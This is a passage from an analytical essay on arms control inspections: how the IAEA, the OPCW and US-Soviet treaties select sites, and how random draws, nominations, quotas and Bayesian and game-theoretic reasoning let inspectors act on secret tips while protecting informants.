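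The IAEA's guide gives an example of the first kind. On the second morning of a visit to check the design of a research reactor, inspectors requested access by letter, at two hours' notice, to the site's waste treatment and storage buildings. They gave the purpose as assuring the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities, and said they would look round, take photographs and interview staff. The host could not have told from the stated purpose whether a tip lay behind the request.

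If the engineer from the chemical works had worked at a nuclear research centre instead, inspectors could have used the two powers together. They could have arrived for a routine inspection on a date that needed no explanation, then asked to see the storeroom and given the standard reason. The protocol requires them to give a reason but not the source of their information, so the standard reason can conceal that a request rests on a tip about a building on a declared site.

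As with a random draw, this works only if inspectors often do the same where they have no tip. The protocol forbids the IAEA to verify the host's information "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot say they are working through every building in turn. But choosing a few buildings by lot would still be selective, and nothing in the article appears to rule it out. According to the guide, operators can sometimes anticipate a two-hour request, for example after they have reported important changes to a site. Recently changed buildings therefore offer better cover for a request based on a tip than a storeroom that has looked the same for decades.

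The IAEA is also legally required to let the host explain a question or inconsistency before it requests access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the access. A host that later learned of the tip could complain that inspectors had used the general reason to avoid asking it for an explanation. The IAEA could answer that an unconfirmed report from another government is not yet an inconsistency, and that it was checking for undeclared activity, as it had said. That seems a fair reading, though it becomes harder to defend as the tip becomes more precise.

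The IAEA cannot cite the general reason when it seeks access to an undeclared place away from the site. It has to state its specific concern, and it first asks to take environmental samples, usually with cloth wipes that pick up traces of nuclear material. Such a request reveals the suspicion behind it, as a challenge inspection does.

### North Korea, 1993

Before the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's main way to reach an undeclared place was a special inspection. Under paragraphs 73 and 77 of the standard agreement, it can seek one if it finds the host's information and explanations inadequate. It must first consult the host, and the host must agree to any wider access. If they disagree, the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the IAEA, can declare that action is essential and urgent.

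In the best-known case, North Korea reported in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples from the plant suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites nearby that might hold the missing waste and that workers seemed to have tried to hide. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites.

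Later that month the IAEA showed the photographs to the Board in a closed session, and the Board called on North Korea to let the inspectors in. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and the special inspection never took place.

Inspectors had collected the samples openly, so the IAEA could use them as its own evidence that North Korea's account was wrong. The samples could not show where the waste was, and for that the IAEA needed the photographs. Once it had named the two places and asked the Board for support, it could no longer hide that its request rested on intelligence. North Korea could infer what American satellites had seen, and so could every government at the meeting, including China and Libya, which both voted against referring the case to the UN Security Council that April. The United States could accept this because revealing what a satellite had seen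 did not endanger anyone working at the plant.

### The dispute over state-level selection

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme that routine safeguards, which watched only declared facilities, had missed. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, traces both integrated safeguards and the "State-level concept" to that failure. Under this concept, the IAEA looks at a country's nuclear activities as a whole, considers how the country might make a bomb, and directs inspections at the most likely routes, so two countries with identical reactors may receive different inspections.

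The standard agreement already allowed some of this. Paragraph 81 requires the IAEA to consider a country's fuel cycle and the quality of its accounting when it sets the number and timing of inspections. In practice, the IAEA had treated countries uniformly. The consultants who met in 1984 supported trials of random selection but did not recommend varying the standards according to each country's fuel cycle.

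The argument became public in 2012, when Russia and several other members demanded a full explanation of the concept. Russia objected that the IAEA might rely on information from other countries' intelligence services, which could be false or politically motivated, and that officials' opinions about a country would replace uniform criteria. Argentina, Brazil and Iran were among the other states with doubts. The General Conference, which includes all members, asked the secretariat for a report. The secretariat issued it in 2013 and a longer supplement in 2014.

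The secretariat replied that the concept created no new rights for the IAEA or duties for states. It said inspectors would vary their work according to six objective factors, none of them political, such as a country's fuel cycle, the competence of its accounting system and the IAEA's past experience there. The secretariat would review outside information for credibility before using it, and the IAEA's Statute had always invited members to supply information they thought helpful. Russia continued to object, but the reply satisfied enough governments for the work to continue, and within a few years the secretariat had drawn up individual approaches for more than 130 states.

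Both sides had a reasonable point. An inspectorate that refused outside information could miss another secret nuclear program like Iraq's. But if outside information shapes the selection, a government can direct inspectors at its rivals by giving them false information, and the target cannot examine the evidence. Any system for hiding tips has this fault, because its secrecy protects forgers and honest informers equally.

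Iran made the same complaint in 2020. That January, the IAEA asked under the Additional Protocol to take samples at two places that Iran had not declared. The agency's questions drew partly on Iranian documents that Israeli agents had removed from Tehran in 2018. Iran refused, saying that fabricated material from intelligence services placed it under no obligation. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate, with Russia and China voting against. Iran let the inspectors in at the end of August but stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

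None of this has changed the model texts. The NPT Briefing Book for 2026 reprints the same paragraphs on random inspections and the same article on complementary access that governments approved decades ago. The dispute is about how the IAEA makes its choices under them. The agency does not publish its approaches to individual states, so a host cannot look up how likely a particular visit was, whereas it largely can with the OPCW's weights. This makes a tip easier to hide, but it also lets a suspicious host assume that there was one.

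## Getting a suspicion into the selection: nominations and quotas

A plain random draw takes no account of tips. Governments have considered two ways for a state to act on a tip without saying why. One is to let each state nominate particular sites for a higher chance of being drawn. The other is to give each state a quota, a fixed number of inspections a year that it can use on any listed site. Diplomats worked out a system of nominations for the Chemical Weapons Convention but never agreed to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, used quotas to inspect each other's missile bases for much of the period after 1988.

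### A hundred points for every state

Switzerland and the United States put forward a method for handling the "proposals by States Parties" that the Convention requires the OPCW's Secretariat to weigh in its draw. On 5 February 2004 the United States held a workshop to explain the method, because most of the diplomats who had to approve it lacked technical backgrounds and had struggled with the mathematics. *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague to Washington, describes the workshop.

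Under the proposal, each participating state has 100 points to spread over chemical sites by any method it likes, and the Secretariat averages the states' points for each site. If 25 states take part, and one gives a site 50 points, another gives it 25 and the rest give it none, the site's average is 3. The Secretariat also spreads 100 points of its own, based on what it knows about the sites, but it may not give more than 5 to one site or 15 to one country. The draw picks a country and then a site within it, and both steps take into account geography, the Secretariat's points and the states' points.

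Governments don't have to explain their nominations. A government that had heard the engineer's story could put points on the small plant outside the provincial town without mentioning the night shift. The Secretariat would see the form, but the host would see at most an average.

James Bradley, the American expert who presented the method, discussed what would happen if several states agreed to aim their points at one country. Five states that put all their points on sites in one country would supply 20% of the nomination points if 25 states took part, but only 5% if a hundred did. The proposal therefore gave nominations their full weight only once at least 25 states had sent them in. If the weight rose in proportion to the number of states up to that point, no single state could ever control more than 4% of the full weight.

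Small delegations would have struggled to judge the sites themselves, because there were about 4,000 inspectable sites and they would have had to obtain and read all the declarations. The Americans suggested simple rules instead. A state could give its points to sites that work with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine in the five neighbouring countries, or to the ten countries with the most sites, or it could copy the Secretariat.

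A rule of this kind would also give a state an innocent explanation for its nominations. But if the state kept applying the rule as before, a tip would not affect which sites it nominated. To act on the tip, it would have to depart from the rule or adopt one that happened to favour the suspected site. That might work for a tip about a large pesticide works near the border, but no sensible rule would favour the engineer's small, ordinary plant.

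To show how the method might work, the Americans handed out a sample form on which delegates could favour a regional group, a list of countries, or sites that work with the three elements. Of about 45 people in the room, 15 filled it in. Some favoured such sites in a regional group, and others listed countries that interested them. Even if every form came from a different country, 15 would have fallen short of the 25 the proposal required.

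### What one nomination could do

The following illustration is invented, and it uses a one-step draw, which is simpler than the Swiss-American method. Suppose that geography, the Secretariat's information and nominations each decide a third of a site's chance. Twenty-five states nominate, one of them puts all 100 points on a single site, and no other state gives that site any. Its average is 4 points out of 100, so the nomination alone gives it this chance in each draw:

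⅓ × 4/100 = 1.33%

If the Secretariat makes 110 draws for the year, the chance that the site comes up at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.0133)^110 ≈ 77%

An average site among 4,300 would have about a 2.6% chance of a visit. A single government could therefore make a visit to one plant about thirty times as likely. The table shows how the chance from the nomination alone falls if the state puts fewer points on the site or more states take part.

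| Points the state puts on the site | 25 states take part | 50 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 52% | 31% |
| 10 | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 7% | 4% | 2% |

Even with 25 states taking part, as in the bottom row, a state could still use its points discreetly. Giving 5 points to a suspected site would roughly quadruple an average plant's chance of inspection, and the state could spread the other 95 over sites it does not suspect. Those sites would act as decoys, because inspectors would visit some of them without any intelligence behind the choice. But a visit to the suspected site would remain unlikely in any one year, because all 100 points are worth only about one and a half visits a year among 25 states, however the state divides them.

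Wide participation protects countries from a hostile group, but it also gives an honest government with a good tip less influence over the selection. If a hundred states took part, a government would have to put every point on the engineer's plant to get a one-in-three chance of a visit.

Averaging hides which state nominated a site, provided the Secretariat keeps the figures secret. If the host learned that its plant had exactly 4 points in a year when 25 states took part, it would guess that one government had given the plant all its points. But the Secretariat publishes the rest of its formula, and members who like to check the draw might not accept that a third of it is secret. Even if they did, averaging would not hide that somebody had raised the plant's chance, because the host would still see inspectors arrive at a plant that the published factors made very unlikely to be chosen.

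### The objections, and the methods that followed

In the afternoon the workshop turned to politics. Nobody argued that the existing method met the treaty's requirements, and some delegates strongly disliked it, but the delegates did not agree on a replacement.

India objected most, asking why the draw should pick a country before a site and why the same factors, geography in particular, should count at both steps. Brazil insisted that any method respect the Convention's annex on confidentiality, presumably because states would need other countries' declarations to make informed nominations. Italy feared that the process would become political if the Secretariat and member states could assign points against individual countries.

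The drafters could meet India's objection by drawing sites in one step. Italy's was harder to answer, because governments submit the same form whether they nominate a plant on a sound tip or out of spite. If the Secretariat asked for reasons, it could tell the two apart more often, but nominations would no longer protect the source. The 25-state threshold limits the damage from spiteful nominations without trying to identify them, which is probably the best a system can do when states don't give reasons.

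The talks went on for three more years. Sengupta and Hassan date the written Swiss-American proposal to 12 March 2004, five weeks after the workshop. In May 2005 Johan Verboom, the Dutch diplomat then leading the talks, proposed a one-step draw that kept the nomination points. A proposal of 22 May 2007 also kept the points and used the square roots that the OPCW still applies to geography and relevance. Three days later the Director-General announced an interim rule that adopted the geography and relevance parts but dropped the nominations.

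When the OPCW revised the selection rule in 2011, it called the new version interim too, because the method still took no account of states' proposals. Members have apparently still not agreed on a replacement, so the interim arrangement has lasted 19 years. A state with a tip about a declared chemical plant therefore has no formal way to make that plant more likely to be selected.

### Seven inspections or three

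Quotas became a serious issue in the talks on banning nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In August 1958, scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year in continental areas would be indistinguishable from a deep explosion of about five kilotons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Teams from about 180 control posts around the world would inspect the unidentified events. CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* estimated that there would be perhaps 100 demands for inspection a year.

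In this plan, a request would always rest on a signal. In an oral history published by ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, an American who took part in the talks said that inspection meant following up a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph". Such a signal would have been good cover for a tip. If a spy reported a secret test and instruments had recorded an unexplained tremor nearby, the request could cite the tremor and leave out the spy. But a test too small to register would have left no signal to cite.

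The Soviet Union suspected that the inspections would help American spies, and the argument moved from which events to inspect to how many. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that Moscow accepted on-site inspections in principle in June 1957 but refused to specify a number. ICAAD's *Brief Summary*, an American background paper from 1960, broadly accepted the Soviet ideas about which events should be eligible but rejected a quota based on a "purely political decision".

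The two sides were still arguing about this in January 1963. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko complained that Washington still tied the number of inspections to the number of unidentified tremors. The United States came down to ten inspections a year and then to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

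The two sides even disputed whether Washington had already agreed to three inspections. A Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the Geneva disarmament conference that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had accepted that number in New York the previous autumn. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) contains the letter that Dean's colleagues asked him to write about the conversation. The treaty that the powers signed that summer did not ban underground tests, partly because they could not agree on the number of inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

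The American way of setting the number had a weakness for anyone who wanted to protect a source. If the number of inspections follows the number of suspicions, the host can learn something about those suspicions by counting requests. A fixed quota that a state always uses up avoids this, but it has to be large enough to leave visits to spare. A state with two real suspicions a year can use only one visit on an event that does not interest it if its quota is three, but five if its quota is seven.

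Better seismic instruments would have helped to detect tests, but they would also have left fewer unexplained tremors to serve as cover for a request based on a spy's report. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records that William Foster, who led the American side in the January talks, argued that automatic seismic stations could reduce the number of unidentified events and the area that inspectors would have to search.

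### Naming the missile base on arrival

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave the United States and the Soviet Union each a quota of inspections that did not depend on any signal. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. After the first visits to check each side's list of bases, each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

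The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections* describes the inspection procedure. A team of ten flew to a fixed point of entry, such as Moscow or Dulles airport near Washington. The team leader named the site and gave its coordinates only after arriving, and the host then had nine hours to get the team there. American escorts knew 16 hours ahead that Soviet inspectors were coming, but not where they wanted to go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*.

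In April 1989 two Soviet teams landed in Washington. One asked to see a missile storage facility in Huntsville, Alabama, and the other a former launch test centre near Cape Canaveral, Florida, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported. The treaty did not require either team to explain its choice.

The American inspectors had the same freedom. General Roland Lajoie ran the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States had set up for this work. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk from the treaty's early years, he said that his agency could check any site the treaty covered "for whatever reason". He also stressed that the treaty did not allow inspections anywhere at any time, and that his teams could go only to the 133 inspectable facilities on the Soviet side's list.

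If the Americans had spread their 20 visits a year over those facilities by lot, each facility would have had about a 15% chance of a visit in any given year. The 185 visits would have been enough to see every facility once and some twice. The Soviet Union had the same number of visits for only about 32 Western sites, so each site could expect inspectors in roughly two years out of three. Equal quotas therefore gave the Soviet Union more cover than the United States, because a visit to any one American base was less surprising.

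Both sides used all 60 of their short-notice inspections in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, so neither could infer anything from how often the other asked. If a government had saved its inspections until it had a tip, every request would have been a warning to the other side.

The treaty also made visits look much alike, whether or not the team was following a tip. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* lists what a team could carry, mostly tape measures, scales, cameras and torches, and notes that a visit could last 24 hours. The two sides could agree to add up to eight hours but never did in the first three years.

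At some bases, inspectors could also act on a tip about a single missile. The Soviet Union was converting bases for the banned SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, to the permitted SS-25, which carried one. Both came in sealed canisters. Inspectors measured the neutrons outside each canister and compared them with measurements from known missiles. If the readings differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Whatever the readings showed, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened. Because the inspectors made the choice, they could have picked a canister that an informer had described, and the Soviet escorts could not have distinguished this from a random pick.

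A visit to a converted base needed no special explanation, since both governments knew why such bases interested the Americans. A visit to a closed base would certainly have made the hosts wonder, though the treaty did not oblige the Americans to explain it. Lajoie mentioned a closed base in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly going to become a sanatorium, and said the United States could go back to it whenever it chose.

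### How the Americans chose

In January 1988, Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the US arms control agency, wrote in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that satellites and electronic eavesdropping would supply the reasons for short-notice visits. He doubted that the visits would settle much, because if inspectors found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence. The nine-hour limit was a partial answer, since it gave the host little time to clear a base once it knew which one the inspectors wanted to see. Lajoie also pointed out that the missiles were large and easy to recognise.

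The inspection agency did not make policy itself. A committee of senior defence officials passed on guidance from several departments, and one of the agency's three deputy directors dealt with counterintelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Intelligence officers could therefore have influenced the choice of sites. Lajoie does not explain in the talk how the agency chose particular sites, and it is unclear whether the United States ever visited bases that did not interest it to disguise its interest in others. Its 20 visits a year would have allowed this. It also had ordinary reasons to visit bases it did not suspect, such as checking that they were still empty, and those visits would have worked as decoys even if nobody intended them to.

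The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a report for the US Congress, explains why intelligence and inspections are hard to combine. Intelligence often succeeds because the other side does not know how it works, while the two governments negotiate every detail of an inspection. A quota eases that difficulty because the governments negotiate the number of visits, the equipment and the list of sites, but neither has to reveal why it chose a particular site.

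### Eighteen visits a year

Later treaties also set quotas. The START treaty of 1991 allowed random, short-notice inspections of deployed missiles to check that they carried no more warheads than the host had reported, and had a separate category for "suspect sites" where banned activity might occur. New START, which replaced it in 2011, allowed 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States made 16 inspections and Russia 17 in the treaty's first 11 months, so both again used nearly their full quotas.

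Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, said that when Russia declared an inspection, the United States would often declare one a day or so later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That habit could have given the timing of an American inspection an innocent explanation. If U.S. intelligence learned something about a Russian base just before Russia declared an inspection, an American request the next day would have looked like the usual reply. The habit would have been less useful for a tip that arrived when Russia had not recently declared an inspection.

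A quota gives no access if the host stops cooperating. New START inspections had paused by August 2022, and the United States and Russia were arguing over whether Western sanctions prevented Russian inspectors from travelling (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Secrecy, fairness and cost

A quota in a treaty between two states hides the reason for a visit but not who wanted it. That could endanger the engineer's colleague, because if the neighbouring state used one of its visits on the plant, the security officers would connect it with the engineer's flight. Under a system of nominations, the points might have come from any of 25 or more states. The officers would still suspect the neighbour, but with less reason.

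However, more people would handle nominations. Staff at an international body would have to process the forms, and some of them may be citizens of the inspected state. Under a quota, the tip stays within one government. Its inspectors need to know only where to go, so they can truthfully say that nobody told them why.

A quota also gets inspectors to a site faster than a nomination does. Because the OPCW selects sites before the year begins, a state that received a tip in January could wait almost two years for a visit. Lajoie said that within 30 hours or so of a Soviet team's arrival, his staff got it to the site it had named. A quota also guarantees the visit, while a nomination gives the state at best a good chance of one, and the state loses most of that chance if it tries to be discreet.

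Nominations are fairer in one respect, because every state has the same 100 points whether or not it has spies and satellites. A government with neither can follow a simple rule or copy the Secretariat. But a group of states can aim their points at a rival, whose only reply is to nominate their sites in turn. A quota between two states protects against this better, because each has the same number of visits and knows that abuse will invite the same treatment. But it cannot equalise what the two sides expose, since the Soviet Union had about four times as many facilities to open as the United States and its allies.

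That balance would be hard to reproduce in a treaty with many members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193. If each could order just one industry inspection a year, they would use up nearly all of the 200 that the OPCW carried out in 2025. If smaller members let allies use their inspections, the problem of collusion would return. Nominations suit a large organisation better because they redirect inspections that it would carry out anyway.

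Nominations would therefore cost little in travel. The expense would come from reading thousands of declarations and running the system, and delegates at the 2004 workshop asked the Secretariat to estimate the extra work. Quotas between the superpowers were expensive. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the nine-hour limit meant the US Air Force had to keep transport planes ready at short notice, with others in reserve, to fly Soviet teams to the American bases. Diplomatic approval for a special flight into the Soviet Union had usually taken up to 30 days, which would have given about a month's warning of each visit, so the two governments also had to set up standing clearances and fixed air routes.

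Under a quota, each decoy inspection also leaves a state with one fewer to use on a real suspicion. Under the INF Treaty, this mattered less in the first three years, when each side had 20 inspections a year, than in the last five, when each had 10. Governments could not easily judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that outsiders could not compare the cost of more inspections with that of more intelligence gathering, because the government kept so much about intelligence gathering secret.

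## Calculating how much a draw conceals

An inspectorate that visits places nobody suspects needs to know how much concealment those visits provide. It can work this out with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The host starts with some belief about whether a tip exists, sees where inspectors go, and revises that belief.

Suppose a host country has 200 declared sites and inspectors draw 10 of them by lot each year. The host is secretly breaking the treaty at one site and thinks there is a 10% chance that a foreign government has a tip about it. These numbers are invented, and the results follow from them by arithmetic.

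### What the guilty host asks

The inspectorate could follow up every tip by reserving one of that year's ten visits for the suspected site and drawing the other nine by lot. If there were a tip in only one year in ten, about one visit in a hundred would rest on secret information. An official might therefore think this gave excellent cover.

That figure is right for a journalist who has the list of visits but does not know where the violation is. The host does know, so it can disregard visits to its 199 innocent sites, which a true tip could not have caused. It can then compare how likely a visit to the guilty site was with and without a tip. Inspectors were certain to visit that site if they had a tip, but had only a 10 in 200 chance, or 5%, of visiting it otherwise.

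Suppose there are 1,000 hosts in this position. Foreign governments have tips about 100 of them, and inspectors visit the guilty site in all 100. In the other 900, the draw sends inspectors to the guilty site 5% of the time, which makes 45 visits. So 145 hosts see inspectors arrive at the guilty site, and 100 of them would be right to blame a tip. A visit therefore raises the host's estimate of the probability of a tip from 10% to 69%. If all 145 hosts looked for an informer, 45 would be looking when there was none.

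The other 855 hosts get through the year without a visit to the guilty site. Because this inspectorate always acts on its tips, each of them can be sure there was no tip. This helps a violator, who can carry on knowing that nobody has informed on him so far.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly if the beliefs are written as odds:

odds after the visit = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 10% belief that there was a tip is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier a visit is with a tip than without one. A visit has a 100% chance with a tip and a 5% chance without one, so the ratio is 20. Multiplying the original odds by 20 gives 20 to 9, or a 69% belief that there was a tip. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?*, an explanatory essay on data privacy, describes the likelihood ratio as a measure of how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the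 other.

### Trading detection for concealment

The inspectorate could hide its tip better by acting on it only some of the time. If a tip raised the site's chance of a visit from 5% to 25%, the ratio would be 5 and the host's belief after a visit would be 36%. A year without a visit would no longer prove anything, since it would only lower the belief to 8%. But inspectors would miss the guilty site three years in four.

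More visits would also help. With 100 visits a year, each site has a 50% chance of a visit even without a tip. The inspectorate can then visit the tipped site every time, and the ratio is only 2, which raises the host's belief to 18%. But this takes ten times as many visits, nearly all of them to sites where nothing is wrong.

The table compares these choices with a few others. The last column assumes that the tip stays good for three years and that the site's chance of being drawn is the same each year.

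| Visits a year | Chance of a visit without a tip | Chance with a tip | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a visit | Belief after a year without one | Chance of reaching the site within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 5% | 25% | 5 | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% | 10 | 53% | 6% | 88% |
| 10 | 5% | 100% | 20 | 69% | 0% | 100% |
| 40 | 20% | 100% | 5 | 36% | 0% | 100% |
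| 100 | 50% | 100% | 2 | 18% | 0% | 100% |

The chance of reaching the tipped site is the ratio multiplied by the baseline rate. An inspectorate that will accept a ratio of 5 has a 25% chance of reaching the site in a year with 10 visits, and is certain to reach it with 40. To keep the host's belief at or below 50%, it could accept a ratio of no more than 9. It would then have a 45% chance with 10 visits and would need 23 to be certain.

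These results depend on how strongly the host suspected beforehand. If an engineer from the guilty site had just fled abroad, the host might start at 50% instead of 10%. A ratio of 20 would then raise that to 95%, and even a ratio of 2 would raise it to 67%. A host that started at 1% would reach only 17% with a ratio of 20.

The more sites a host is cheating at, the harder it is for the host to notice a tip, because inspectors are much more likely to visit a guilty site by chance. Suppose the host is cheating at five sites and still thinks there is a 10% chance of a tip, which could be about any of them. If inspectors visit exactly one of the five, the ratio is 4 even when the inspectorate reserves a visit for the tip, and the host's belief that there was a tip rises only to 31%.

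The host also has to guess how the inspectorate treats its tips. An inspectorate might quietly limit itself to a 25% chance of visiting a site named in a tip, but a host that assumed it always acted on tips would still reach a belief of 69% after a visit. The inspectorate would then have given up most of its chances to catch the violation without gaining any concealment. To benefit from the limit, it would have to persuade hosts that the limit was real, perhaps by publishing how far any tip can raise a site's chance of inspection.

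### Applying the ratio to real treaties

Baseline inspection rates vary so widely across existing treaties that always visiting a suspected site would reveal much more under some than under others. The next table again starts from a 10% belief. The figures for chemical plants are for the invented country with four hundred plants, and those for the INF Treaty assume that each side chose the sites for its 20 yearly visits at random.

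| Site | Chance of a visit in a year without a tip | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chemical plant in pool C | 1 in 270 | 270 | 97% |
| Chemical plant in pool A | 1 in 16 | 16 | 64% |
| Soviet missile facility | 15% | 6.7 | 42% |
| Western missile facility | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |

The single nomination that made a visit about thirty times likelier would take the belief to 77%.

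These calculations don't show what a host would do at a given level of belief. A government that needs evidence for a court may do nothing at 69%, while a security service that arrests people on suspicion may act at 18%, or may already have been watching everyone at the plant.

### Repeated visits

If each year's draw is independent, the ratios for repeat visits multiply. Suppose a tip raises the site's chance of inspection to 25% every year. Visits in two consecutive years then give a ratio of 5 × 5 = 25, and the host's belief rises to 74%. After a visit in a third consecutive year, it rises to 93%.

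Each year without a visit lowers the host's belief that there is a tip. The chance of such a year is 75% with a tip and 95% without one, a ratio of about 0.79. One visit in five years gives a combined ratio of 1.9 and a belief of 18%, about half what it would have been just after that visit. Two visits in five years give a belief of 58%.

Even a very large draw provides less cover each time inspectors use it. If they make 100 visits a year and always include the tipped site, the host's belief that the site was tipped would be 18% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after five. The inspectorate could avoid this by returning the site to its normal chance of selection after the first visit, which would make sense if that visit had settled the matter. If inspectors found nothing but still believed the tip, they would have good reason to go back, and each extra visit would give the host more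 evidence. A host can also test several years of visits to all its sites together, which makes a pattern easier to see.

### Using a secret through a lottery

Arms control gave rise to a mathematical theory of when to use a secret and when to hide it. Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied gradual disarmament for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Their reports founded the theory of repeated games with incomplete information, in which the same players meet repeatedly and some know things that others do not. The reports were hard to find for decades, until they appeared in the 1995 book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. The mathematician Sylvain Sorin writes in his review of the book that he had read about the reports in 1978 but could not get three of them until a colleague gave him copies.

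In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the informed player must choose between using its information for a quick gain, which risks revealing it, and concealing it to perhaps gain more later.

In the simplest version, two players repeat one of two possible games, and whatever one wins the other loses. Only the first player knows which game it is. Both see every move, so the second player can learn from the first player's moves if they depend on that knowledge. Renault (2018), in a survey also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives three small examples. In one, the first player should use its knowledge fully because the second can't exploit it. In another, the first player should ignore its knowledge, and in the remaining one it does best with a lottery.

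In that game, the informed player chooses Top or Bottom in each round while the rival chooses Left, Middle or Right. The table shows the rival's losses. The two versions, A and B, are equally likely at the start.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Version A, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Version B, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Version B, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed player always plays Top in version A and Bottom in version B, its first move reveals the version. From then on, the rival plays Middle in A and Left in B and loses nothing. If the informed player instead ignores what it knows, the rival can play Right every time, and the rival's gains and losses cancel out on average. Either way, the informed player gets nothing in the long run.

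The informed player does better by drawing lots before the first round to choose one row, which it then plays in every round. The draw picks Top with a probability of 75% in version A and 25% in version B. A rival that sees Top thinks version A is 75% likely. It would lose an average of 3 a round by playing Left, and 1 by playing Middle or Right. The same holds in reverse if it sees Bottom. The informed player can therefore count on an average of at least 1 a round, because the rival has learned enough to stop playing safe but is still unsure which version is being played.

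Renault shows that this works by spreading out the rival's beliefs. Whatever lottery the informed player uses, the rival's belief after seeing a move equals, on average, its belief beforehand. But the informed player can choose any set of beliefs with that average. In the example, it split a belief of 50% into 75% and 25%. To find the best lottery, one can graph what the informed player would earn at each belief if it hid its knowledge from then on. Wherever a straight line between two points on the graph runs above the curve, the informed player gains by splitting the rival's belief between those two points.

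The 200-site example follows the same rule. If the inspectorate reserves a visit for each tip, the host sees a visit to the guilty site 14.5% of the time and then puts the probability of a tip at 69%. The rest of the time it puts the probability at 0%, so the average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is still 10%. If a tip gives the site only a 25% chance of a visit, the host's estimates are 36% after a visit and 8% otherwise, and the weighted average is again 10%. No method of selection can lower the host's average estimate, but the inspectorate can choose how high the estimate goes after a visit.

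That choice matters most when the host acts only above some threshold. Suppose it starts looking for the informer if its belief goes above 50%. A tip that raises the site's chance of being visited to 45% takes the belief to exactly 50%, so the informer stays safe. Visiting the site every time would certainly expose the informer. If the visit is worth 1 and the informer is worth C, the lottery is worth 0.45 and the certain visit is worth 1 − C. The lottery is better if the informer is worth more than 55% of the visit's value.

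Lotteries are not always the best choice. If the informer has already reached safety abroad and no colleagues remain at risk, C may be close to zero and the inspectorate should inspect without a draw. In the example where Renault's informed player should ignore its knowledge over the long run, it should use that knowledge fully if there is only one round. A lottery that delays the visit for a year would also waste a tip about a delivery next Tuesday.

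The theory assumes that the game lasts many rounds with the same secret. Over a limited number of rounds, the informed player can do somewhat better by revealing more. Sorin gives an upper limit on this extra gain per round, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The basic model also treats every loss to the host as a gain to the inspector, but two governments in an arms control treaty may both lose if it collapses. The host can calculate the right beliefs only if it knows which lottery the inspectorate is using.

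### Inspection games and what they leave out

A related branch of game theory studies how an inspector should spread a limited number of visits. In the simplest version of the problem Dresher studied, a violator plans one violation, counts the inspector's visits and waits for a good moment. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this to violators who cheat several times, for example by stealing nuclear material bit by bit until they have enough for a bomb. Both sides do best to act at random while the inspector has some visits left but too few to cover every remaining period.

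His formula gives a schedule for an inspector with one visit to make in three months, if the penalty for a violator who is caught equals the gain for one who is not. The inspector has a one in four chance of visiting in the first month. If he doesn't visit then, he has a one in three chance of visiting in the second month, and if he still hasn't visited, he is certain to visit in the third.

These chances also determine how much cover the inspector has. If he always acts on a tip in the first month, the ratio is 4. If he still has his visit left in the third month, he will come with or without a tip, so the visit reveals nothing. But the violator has been counting and knows that the visit is certain, so he complies that month, and the inspector is least likely to find anything when his cover is best.

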